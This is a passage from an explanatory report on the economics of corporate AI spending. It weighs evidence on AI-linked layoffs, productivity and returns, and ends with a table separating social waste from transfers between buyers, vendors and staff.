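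Other studies don't find fewer jobs. Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots had about the same change in total hours as workplaces that didn't. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a study of nearly 22,000 firms by Ramp and the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, in which headcount at the heaviest AI spenders grew by 10.2% in two years. Those firms spent an average of $33 per employee per month, which could hardly have caused so much growth, so it is more likely that growing firms buy more AI.

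Large companies attribute some job cuts to AI, but their announcements are poor evidence of what AI can do. *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI's Impact on Jobs* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) points out that companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to hide such cuts. *Tech companies are blaming massive layoffs on AI* (University of Sydney, 2026) separates companies that need fewer people because of AI from companies that cut staff to pay for it. In the payroll example, dismissing ten engineers restores profit in the first year even if the tools do nothing, because customers may take longer than that to notice the missing work. A recovery in profit after layoffs therefore doesn't show that the tools pay off.

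The main study of AI investment and layoffs, by a team at the University of Pittsburgh, covers American public companies over five years. It combined hundreds of announcements with company accounts and millions of staff reviews from the website Glassdoor (described in Ma, 2026, *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*). As companies announced more AI investments, they also announced more AI-related job cuts, and some cut jobs first to free money for AI. Share prices hardly moved, on average, after the layoff announcements. Staff comments about AI became much more negative, and companies where staff felt better about AI tended to be more productive. Executives' optimism on earnings calls had no significant relationship with productivity.

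Ma concludes that laying people off in the name of AI defeats its own purpose. The evidence for this is mostly correlation, and staff at a struggling company may dislike AI because the company is struggling. Share prices also react only to what investors didn't already expect. If the company keeps 90 engineers and saves $3.3 million on payroll, their output would have to fall by about 11%, a large drop, to cancel the saving, since each 1% fall costs about $300,000.

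A Gartner survey gives a better reason to doubt that job cuts are the main source of returns. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the survey covered 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Among companies that had piloted AI or other autonomous technology, 80% had cut staff, and those reporting high returns had done so about as often as those reporting low returns. Because the executives estimated the returns themselves, the survey shows that job cuts weren't linked to satisfaction with AI, but it is weaker evidence about profit.

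### Which outcomes are waste

A company whose profit stays flat after it spends money on AI tools may have passed a large gain to other people or wasted the money, and its accounts can look the same in both cases.

| What happens | Buyer's profit | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Competition lowers prices or improves products | Flat | Better off |
| Staff have easier work or more free time | Lower by the AI bill | Better off if staff value this more than the tools cost |
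| The vendor charges more for the same tokens | Lower | About the same, since the money only changes hands |
| Staff work longer without extra pay | Flat or higher | Better off only if the output is worth more than the lost free time |
| Staff use tokens on work that nobody needs | Lower | Worse off |
| Colleagues spend time sorting out poor AI output | Lower | Worse off |

Whether society gains from job cuts depends on what happens to the people who leave. If 80 engineers do the work of 100 and the other 20 find equally useful work, society gains the output of 20 people for the cost of the tokens. If those 20 stay unemployed, the company may save just as much, but society loses the work they could have done.

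Even when tokens are wasted, part of the money spent on them is a transfer to the vendor. Suppose engineers spend the whole $3.6 million on work of no value, and the vendor's costs are half its price. The buyer loses $3.6 million, the vendor gains $1.8 million, and society loses the other $1.8 million in computing and electricity. The buyer also loses whatever useful work its engineers could have done in that time.
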